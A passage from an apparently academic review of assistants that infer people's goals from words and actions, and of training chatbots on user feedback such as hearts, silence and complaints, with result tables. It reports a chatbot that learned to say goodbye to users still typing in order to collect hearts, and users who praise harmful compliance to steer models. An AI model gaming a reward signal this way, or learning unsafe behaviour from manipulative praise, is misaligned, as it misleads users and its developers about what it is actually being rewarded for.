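*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, an assistant that infers a person's goal from her actions and her spoken or written request. In one setting, a person and a robot move around a grid to collect one of four coloured gems. Locked doors block the way, and each key opens a door of its own colour. The person may ask for "the red key" when there are three red keys. In the other setting, she puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", and the assistant must infer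 that she wants three of each.

CLIPS assumes that she has a plan for both of them and that her request summarises part of it. Its speaker model has four steps:

1. She picks a goal and works out a joint plan, with better plans more likely.
2. She takes the actions worth mentioning from the next part of the plan, such as picking up keys and unlocking doors.
3. She picks a few of them at random to form a command, which the program writes in a formal notation.
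4. She puts the command into ordinary words.

A language model supplies the probabilities for the last step. Such models work by assigning a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, so multiplying these along a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. Tan and colleagues show the model 12 or 18 examples of formal commands with everyday versions, then a new command, and read off the probability of what the person actually said. For a plan π, the likelihood of the utterance u is a sum over the commands c that the plan could have produced:

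P(u | π) = Σ_c P(u | c) · P(c | π)

The assistant multiplies this by the probability of the person's actions under the plan, and applies Bayes' rule.

Suppose the yellow gem needs a red key, the green gem needs a blue key, and the blue gem needs both. Someone who wants the yellow gem can ask only for the red key. Someone who wants the blue gem asks for the red key, the blue key or both with equal probability. The speaker says "Can you pass me the red key?" The language model gives this sentence a probability of 0.02 if the command is about the red key, 0.001 if it is about both keys, and almost zero if it is about the blue key.

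| Goal | Likelihood of the words | After the words | Likelihood of her steps | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow gem | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| Blue gem | 0.007 | 0.26 | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| Green gem | about 0 | about 0 | 0.3 | about 0 |

From the words alone, the yellow gem is more likely, because someone who needed two keys might well have mentioned the other one. Her steps towards the blue door reverse that conclusion. It doesn't matter that 0.02 is small, because only the differences between the candidates matter, as *Language and Experience* (2025) notes. That paper uses a language model in the same way to interpret advice about video games.

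This speaker picks what to mention at random. Unlike the speaker in the Rational Speech Acts model, she doesn't consider whether "the red key" will be clear to a listener who can see three red keys. The assistant can tell which key she means only because it knows which one fits her plan.

Tan and colleagues used base models, which have learned to continue text without further training to follow instructions, because that training can make a model's probabilities overconfident. *AutoToM* (2025) instead asks the model whether an utterance is likely, given the speaker's beliefs and goal. Its prompt also covers speakers who are trying to hinder others, and treats their words as likely when the words differ from the speakers' beliefs. CLIPS has no such case, so it would treat a misleading request as sincere.

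### Choosing how to help

An assistant of this kind must not treat its own actions as evidence of what the user wants. If it has stood still so far and assumes that she planned this, it will conclude that she wants something that needs no help. CLIPS therefore infers her goal only from what she says and does.

CLIPS also chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that remain possible, rather than planning only for the most likely one. In one problem, the person asks it to unlock a red door, and there are two. The first leads only to the blue gem, which is slightly more likely to be her goal, and the second leads to both the blue and the green gem. CLIPS unlocks the second. A version that picked one goal according to its probability and planned only for that goal unlocked the riskier first door 66% of the time.

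The researchers compared CLIPS with several alternatives on 30 grid problems and 25 household problems that they wrote. Like CLIPS, the literal listener used a language model to interpret the request, but it ignored the person's actions and goals. Its efficient version did whatever satisfied the words fastest, and its naive version chose at random among the things the words could refer to. GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can interpret images, received the rules and a picture of the grid. A hundred people also judged the grid problems.

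| Grid problems | Probability given to the true goal | Precision of help | Recall of help | Plan length relative to CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 |
| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – |
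| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |

No method could always identify the goal, because some problems fit more than one. The clearest evidence for the speaker model is the gap between the literal listener and the words-only version. Both used a language model to score the same sentence, but the words-only version also inferred what goal would have led to the request, and it chose the right help much more often. In the household problems, the literal listener had higher precision than the words-only version (0.64 against 0.59) but lower recall (0.70 against 0.96). CLIPS again did best, with a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00.

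GPT-4V's score is weaker evidence against using a language model alone, because the model often misread the picture and sometimes described keys that weren't there. The test therefore measured how well it read images as much as how well it understood what people mean. Newer models might do much better.

The words helped partly because they let the assistant infer the goal sooner. The actions-only assistant could still work out most goals eventually. When it could keep watching and updating its inferences as it helped, its precision rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans were only 15% longer than those of CLIPS.

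### Noisy speech and unlisted goals

CLIPS received typed sentences and a short list of possible goals. Later systems relaxed each of these conditions.

Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SIFToM*, applied the idea to speech that a robot can't hear clearly. In their demonstration, a person puts a bowl and milk on the table and asks for the cereal box, which the speech recogniser hears as "the CD box". The robot can't see a CD. It combines how well each possible goal fits the person's actions with a language model's estimate of how well that goal fits the misheard words, and fetches the cereal. In simulated homes with noise, accents and mispronunciations, the method identified the right task 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternative and 80% for people. On 36 videos of a real kitchen task, it scored 83%, compared with 65% for the best alternative and 100% for people. The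 method still needs a complete list of goals in advance.

Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, infer a person's goal without a fixed list of possibilities. Their robot, BALI, helps someone cook after hearing something like "I want a quick Italian dinner". A language model proposes dishes that fit the person's words and actions so far, scores them, and adds or removes dishes as the person continues. The robot asks a question when it is uncertain enough to justify interrupting, and waits longer before asking another if it has just asked one.

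They tested it on 967 simulated cooking sessions without telling the robot which 30 recipes were possible.

| Method | Unnecessary steps per session | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model alone | 11.4 | 45% |
| Dialogue only | 13.4 | 57% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 79% |

When it asked no questions, BALI guessed the exact dish only slightly more often than the dialogue-only method, but it wasted far fewer steps, probably because many of its wrong guesses needed the same ingredients as the correct dish. Most of the improvement in guessing came from asking roughly two questions per session. Removing the list also has drawbacks. BALI has no explicit model of what a person would say, and Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's scores vary and are hard to interpret. In three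 trials with a real robot, BALI took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step.

### Where each approach would fail

Masked IRL and CLIPS both combine words with behaviour, but Masked IRL learns how a person likes a task done, while CLIPS infers the person's current goal. The assistant that inferred rewards from flight requests needed to do both, since it had to book the requested flight and remember why the customer wanted it.

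CLIPS would have trouble with "Stay away from my laptop", because its speaker can only mention planned actions, such as fetching a key, and this sentence describes none. The language model would still give the sentence a tiny probability under every command, and the assistant would treat differences between those probabilities as evidence about the speaker's goal. Masked IRL would have trouble with "Pass me the red key", because its mask could mark the keys' positions as relevant but would not show which red key the speaker needed.

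Masked IRL is also too quick to treat unmentioned features as irrelevant. An owner who says "Stay away from my laptop" presumably also wants her coffee kept upright, but the mask marks the cup's tilt as irrelevant, and the penalty then discourages the reward from depending on it. Her demonstrations can still outweigh the penalty. The chat-game learner that marked down every unmentioned feature made a similar assumption. Hwang and colleagues built their instructions from the simulated person's own preferences, so their experiments don't test what happens when someone leaves out a feature she cares about. QuickLAP handles such omissions better because an unmentioned feature keeps roughly the weight it already had.

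CLIPS can go badly wrong when the person plans badly. In the one grid problem where it inferred the wrong goal, the person had acted inefficiently, and the assistant confidently helped her towards the wrong gem. It would probably make a similar mistake if she wanted something that wasn't on its list of possible goals. An explicit speaker model at least makes such assumptions easy to find and change. In Masked IRL, the corresponding assumptions are inside the language model's answer, and the mask comes with no measure of the model's uncertainty.

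Both systems also treat a person's movements as work on the task, not as signals. If the person chose a move to show which of two goals she had in mind, the systems would not account for that intent, just as the literal robot does not in Lazarski and Fisac's block game.

A mask also can't help with anything the robot doesn't represent. If a cat walks onto the table, none of the 19 numbers gives its position. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets a language model add and broaden features as well as mask them. After "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", it adds the distance to the laptop, extends this to all electronics, and removes a bowl that no longer matters. In the paper's tests, a method that could only add features scored a perfect 1.00 when the robot only needed a new feature, but 0.59 when it had to broaden one it already had.

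The paper models a person's correction as depending on the features she cares about and the features the robot uses, and gives Bayes' rule for inferring the features she cares about from her correction. It then replaces that calculation with questions to the language model. The robot gets a new set of features from each correction, but no estimate of the chance that she meant something else.

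## Chatbot users' replies as a training signal

A household robot gets a few remarks from one owner, while a chatbot gets replies from millions of people, most of whom aren't trying to teach it anything. They thank it, tell it that it misunderstood, or ask the same question again in different words. These replies cost nothing to collect, so developers would like to train on them. They can treat each reply as a score, as in the scalar reading, or try to use its content.

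### Praise and complaints as labels

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in the user replies of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. They separated praise from four kinds of complaint, in which the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong and how to fix it, says only that it is wrong, or asks for something missing. They found feedback in 77 of the 223 conversations they checked by hand. Only nine of the 101 feedback replies were praise.

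A language model then searched the whole collection and found about 174,000 replies containing feedback, with roughly 15 complaints for every piece of praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that users may get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but gain little by thanking it. The labels are rough. On the hand-checked conversations, 43% of the replies the model picked out were correctly identified, and it found 58% of the ones it should have.

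They then trained three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the original models' answers 69% to 81.5% of the time. But the original models had only learned to continue text, so training on almost any decent chat answers would probably have improved them. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the praise itself contributed.

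### Hearts

Feedback from a button is a cleaner label than feedback found by searching conversations. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a message, and about 0.1% of messages get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict the probability of a heart and used its prediction as a reward for a chatbot, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on live users.

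| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often, and the version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said it turn after turn to users who were still typing. Like a robot whose owner says only "Great job," the chatbot couldn't tell what it was being praised for. A heart on a message that contains a cover letter and a warm farewell, for example, could be for either one.

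The predictor also learned the flaws in users' feedback. It was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it gave justified refusals low scores because users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety reward to compensate.

However, past hearts predicted future hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predicted and actual changes in the rate of hearts had a correlation of 0.95.

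### Users who say nothing

About 99.9% of messages get no heart, and Han and colleagues' predictor learned to treat them all as messages that failed to earn one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, argue that this confuses two reasons for silence. They write the feedback Y as a product:

Y = Y* · T

Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer, and T is 1 if she is in a situation where she would act on her opinion, for example by copying the text. Feedback appears only if both are 1.

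Suppose that 60% of users like a chatbot's answer to a factual question and 60% like its reply in a casual chat. Those who like the factual answer copy it 80% of the time, those who like the casual reply copy it 10% of the time, and nobody copies a response they dislike. The chance that a user liked a response she didn't copy is then 0.12/0.52, or 23%, for the factual answer and 0.54/0.94, or 57%, for the casual reply. In the same way, the owner's silence about the dinner hour was informative only to the extent that she would otherwise have mentioned it.

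Wang and colleagues' program estimates both probabilities for each answer and uses them to divide silent users into those who liked the answer and those who didn't. They tested it on three datasets with explicit ratings, hiding many of the ratings as if users had stayed silent. On PKU-SafeRLHF, their predictor explained 79% of the variation in the true ratings, compared with 55% for one that counted silence as dislike. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 52% and 15%.

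The researchers set the rules for when users stayed silent in these tests, and real silence may be harder to interpret. If 5% of users copy an answer, it could be that half of users like it and a tenth of those copy it, or that a tenth like it and half of those copy it. Both cases give the same 5%, so telling them apart requires other information. The proof that the method removes the bias assumes that its estimates of the four possible groups are correct.

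### Rewriting the answer to meet the complaint

A written complaint often contains information about what was wrong, which a heart or silence can't convey. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether training on the content of complaints works better than training only on their polarity (whether a reply is positive or negative). They used conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many users come to compare chatbots, and WildChat, where users got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs.

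They found that in both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many came from users who were trying to get the chatbot to do something harmful and praised it for complying so that it would continue. Polite thanks already make praise a weak signal, but here the user does like the answer. Even a perfect pragmatic listener would conclude that she wants more of the same, and the developer doesn't want the chatbot to learn this from her.

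Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. For each one, they gave GPT-4o-mini the user's request, the chatbot's answer and the complaint, and asked for a better answer. As controls, they had GPT-4o-mini answer the same requests and a random set of requests from scratch, without seeing any complaints. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers.

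The polarity method, KTO, used the original answers, raising the probability of those that drew praise and lowering the probability of those that drew complaints. It depends on an automatic classifier, which agreed with the researchers' labels on only 55% of messages when choosing between praise, complaint and neither.

After the models were trained on WildChat, GPT-4 graded them on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on 500 longer and harder requests from WildBench.

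| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.01 |
| Original answers, polarity only | 6.15 | 24.29 | 5.08 | 11.72 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.74 | 5.96 | 56.16 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 27.97 | 5.77 | 51.66 |
| Answers rewritten to meet the complaint | 6.86 | 23.38 | 6.32 | 31.80 |

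Vicuna scored 6.86 on MT-Bench with the method that uses the content of complaints and 6.15 with the method that uses polarity. The gap reflects both the use of that content and a better teacher. The content method learned from GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models it was teaching and most of the chatbots in the logs, while the polarity method had only the old chatbots' answers to learn from.

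Comparing the last two rows removes this problem, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of answers to the same kind of requests. Showing it the complaint raised Vicuna's MT-Bench score by 0.48 points and Mistral's by 0.55, but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score by 4.6 points and Mistral's by almost 20. When the training data came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the MT-Bench gains were smaller (0.15 for Vicuna and none for Mistral), and both models again scored lower on WildBench.

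Using a better teacher helped more than using users' feedback. Both models got their best WildBench scores from training on the teacher's new answers to random requests, without any feedback.

### One user's complaint, everyone's answer

Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why complaints helped on one test and hurt on the other. WildBench may be too hard for small models to benefit. Or, since its requests are mostly clear and complete, a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may stop following them exactly.

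The second explanation seems more likely because the model learns to produce the rewritten answer from the original request, without seeing the complaint. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, mention a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A model trained on the rewritten answer learns to offer vegan pasta to anyone who asks for pasta. The robotics researchers also asked how broadly a correction should apply, but a correction to a chatbot can affect millions of other people.

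A chatbot user's complaint often doesn't justify changing the answer for everyone who makes the same request. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a language model which complaints did, it chose only 47.9% of them. A person who checked a sample agreed with 86% of its verdicts.

They kept only those complaints and repeated the comparison more fairly, with the same model revising each faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, went from 26% to 53%. So complaints contain information that a model can't always work out for itself.

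A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two versions and usually preferred the one written without the complaint. Even when only the version written with the complaint had fixed the problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash's answers and 54% for Qwen's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that earlier studies underestimated the value of feedback because their automatic judges couldn't recognise the improvement. They attribute this to models being poor judges of answers to problems they can't solve themselves.

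The judge was also shown the request without the complaint, so it often couldn't tell what the user had found lacking. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that this matters a great deal. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, their automatic scorer preferred the answer written with the complaint to the one written from scratch 19% of the time when it saw only the request, and 48% when it also saw the complaint. But 48% is still no better than a tie, so hiding the complaint can't be the whole explanation.

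The evidence from real conversations is also weaker than the percentages suggest. Another language model judged whether each problem was fixed by checking whether the new answer addressed the complaint, and its verdicts agreed with a person's only modestly better than chance (0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was much higher, at 0.81, for answers in which the researchers had planted an error, such as a missing condition in a database command. Among these answers, a simulated complaint raised the share that were fixed from 86% to 96% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 43% to 78% for Qwen.

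### Learning from the next message

Liu and colleagues needed a stronger model to turn complaints into training data. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model as its own teacher, a method called self-distillation. A chatbot can often correct its answer once it has seen the user's reply, so training moves the model towards what it would have said if it had seen the reply in advance.

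Let x be the conversation so far, y the chatbot's answer and o the user's next message. The answer is a series of tokens, each a word or part of a word. The software calculates the probability of every token in the answer twice, once as usual and once with o added to the prompt as a future message to take into account. The score for token i is the logarithm of the ratio:

Aᵢ = ln [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

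Here π is the probability that the model gives. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

In the paper's example, a user asks a chatbot whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The chatbot replies, "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model originally gave "YES" a probability of 0.7 and the comma after it 0.6, and that after seeing the complaint it gives them 0.9 and 0.02. The scores are then +0.25 for "YES" and −3.4 for the comma, so the model learns to keep the "YES" and drop what follows.

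Reading the feedback as a single scalar would have penalized the whole reply, including the correct "YES". As with the small network in the chat game, nobody writes rules to work out what a remark refers to. The message mostly affects only the tokens it bears on. When a user asked for a more formal version of an email, the words "Quick", "Hey" and "Just" got strongly negative scores. When the user moved on to ask what 27 × 4 is, the scores were close to zero throughout.

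Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, chosen because the users had given some kind of feedback. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the same number of randomly chosen conversations.

| Qwen3-8B's score on | Before | After chosen conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
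| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains were modest but appeared on every test when the conversations contained feedback. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on maths and coding. The gains didn't come from copying the answers in the logs, most of which older chatbots had written. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to copy them, its AlpacaEval score dropped to 18.9.

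This avoids the problem of the stronger teacher. But Kleine Buening and colleagues did not train the same models on the polarity of the replies alone, so the results don't show how much better the method is than treating each reply as a scalar reward.

### Simulated users with fixed tastes

The method can also adapt a model to one person. In one test, Qwen3-4B summarised posts for a simulated user who liked short, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Its summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. It did at least as well as the original model with the user's preferences written into its prompt. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

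A longer test used 1,500 exchanges with Qwen3-8B and introduced a new preference, such as a dislike of filler praise, every 500 exchanges. The model learned each new preference without losing the earlier ones.

These simulated users were ideal teachers because they were instructed to comment briefly and only on the preferences in their profile. In effect, they gave purely descriptive feedback about a few features, the kind that taught the pragmatic learner most in the chat game. The same language model played the user and judged the results. None of these simulated users was as inconsistent as the people in the flight experiments, whose choices often did not match their stated preferences.

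Adapting to each user also makes a model easier to manipulate. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish sincere corrections from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. The model would also learn effectively from the users who praised harmful answers.

### What the method assumes about users

An appendix to the paper connects self-distillation to the idea of a hidden reward function. It starts with a model of how the user picks her next message:

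p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o))

Here p(o | x) is how likely the message is in general, and r(x, y, o) is how much the user values how the conversation continues after the chatbot says y and she replies o. This model has the same form as the designer model in inverse reward design. Like the mushroom guide, the user cares about what happens next.

The difference lies in what the learner infers from the message. For a pragmatic listener, the unknown is what the speaker wants. In the appendix, it is the chatbot's answer. The second assumption is that a model that has seen the reply behaves like this use of Bayes' rule:

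π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

Under both assumptions, the average score of an answer, over all the replies the user might send, is r(x, y) − ln Z(x, y), where r(x, y) is the answer's average value to the user and Z(x, y) makes the probabilities of her messages add up to 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues take this to suggest that training on the scores implicitly maximises the user's reward, but stress that the assumptions are idealised.

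The second assumption doesn't fit complaints, though, because Bayes' rule raises the probability of answers that make the user's reply more likely. Suppose the model gives the one-word "YES" a probability of 0.3 and the longer answer 0.7. Users complain 1% of the time after the short answer and 50% of the time after the longer one. After a complaint, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the longer answer to 0.99. Its score is positive, so training would reinforce the answer that users complain about more. The real method does the opposite, as the example about water shows. Praise causes no such conflict, because good answers are the most likely to be praised.

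The term Z also matters, as it did in inverse reward design. If an answer is worth 10 to the user whatever she says next, then r and ln Z are both 10 and the score is 0, the same as for an answer worth 0. Under these assumptions, the average score measures how much an answer changes what the user is likely to say, so an answer that infuriates users can score as high on average as one that delights them.

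The experiments don't depend on this argument. The prompt presents the reply as a future message and tells the model to let it guide the answer. The model has to infer what someone who would write that reply wants and answer accordingly. It acts as a pragmatic listener whose speaker model is whatever it has learned about people from text, so the method can only work as well as the model understands what people mean.

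### How well language models grasp implied meaning

*On the Same Wavelength* (2025) tested this with a party game. A speaker sees a pair of opposites, such as hot and cold, and a target between 0 and 100, and gives a short clue from which a listener guesses the target. For a target of 70 on the scale from hot to cold, the chosen clue was "early winter", and people's guesses averaged 76.3. The study covered 100 problems, with 40 human guesses for each.

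The largest models guessed almost as accurately as people did. Adding an explicit speaker model, in the style of Goodman and Frank, brought no significant improvement, probably in part because the models already reasoned this way. Their written reasoning often considered what else the speaker could have said. Their guesses were also much less varied than people's, which left Bayes' rule little to adjust. A learner whose guesses varied this little would be too sure of what a user wants.

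The speaker model did help when the language model had to give the clues. People who heard clues that Qwen3-32B wrote directly missed the target by 15.5 points on average. When the program generated 32 possible clues and picked one according to how well a listener would understand it, the error fell to 11.9. Clues written by people gave an error of 9.0.

Other tests showed larger gaps in understanding. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 313 people with 25 models in four languages on sentences with "if". People usually take "If you finish the report, you can leave early" to mean that they can't leave early otherwise, but they don't take "If you're hungry, there's soup in the fridge" to mean that there's no soup otherwise. The human participants adjusted their readings to the context in this way, while the models did so only partly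 and very unevenly. Some models always read "if" as "if and only if", and when a literal and an implied reading competed, models tended to choose the literal one.

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, tried to remove this weakness through training. A language model wrote short scenes with an implied meaning, then practised interpreting them by comparing what the speaker said with what she would probably have said if she had meant something else. A control version had the same training without the instruction to make that comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-14B on three tests. PragMega covers many kinds of implied meaning, Ludwig tests whether the model can tell if an indirect reply means yes or no, and MetoQA tests whether it can tell what a word refers to when it stands for something related.

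| | PragMega | Ludwig | MetoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.7 | 82.7 | 71.8 |
| Trained without the comparison | 84.6 | 84.3 | 76.2 |
| Trained with the comparison | 85.8 | 86.5 | 80.3 |
| People | 86.4 | 86.2 | 80.0 |

The trained model matched people on all three. The comparison with other things the speaker could have said added one to four points, although the smallest gain is well within the margin of error. Lin and colleagues had found a similar benefit with flight requests.

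Park and colleagues also sorted the model's mistakes on PragMega by type. After training, cases where the model missed the speaker's point fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15. Cases where it inferred something the context didn't support did not fall. A chatbot that made this last kind of mistake while learning from its users would infer preferences they had never hinted at.
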